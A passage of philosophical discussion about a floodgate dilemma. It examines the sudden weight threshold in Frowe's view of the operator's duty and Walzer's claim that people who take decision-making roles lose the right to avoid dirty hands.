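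The duty appears suddenly, which is awkward for Frowe's view. At a weight of 0.69 the figures are 4.83 and 4.96, so opening the gates is forbidden, and at 0.7 it is compulsory. Many people would expect a range of weights in between where the operator could reasonably do either, particularly as nobody can measure the weight that precisely. Frowe's defenders can answer that an operator who doesn't know the weight may have an excuse for choosing wrongly, but that this doesn't make both choices permissible.

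Even if the usual view is right about bystanders, it may not apply to the operator, who took a job deciding where the water goes. A passer-by who happens to find the switch never agreed to decide who gets hurt. Walzer thinks ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, but that those who take such positions may have no right to keep their hands clean.
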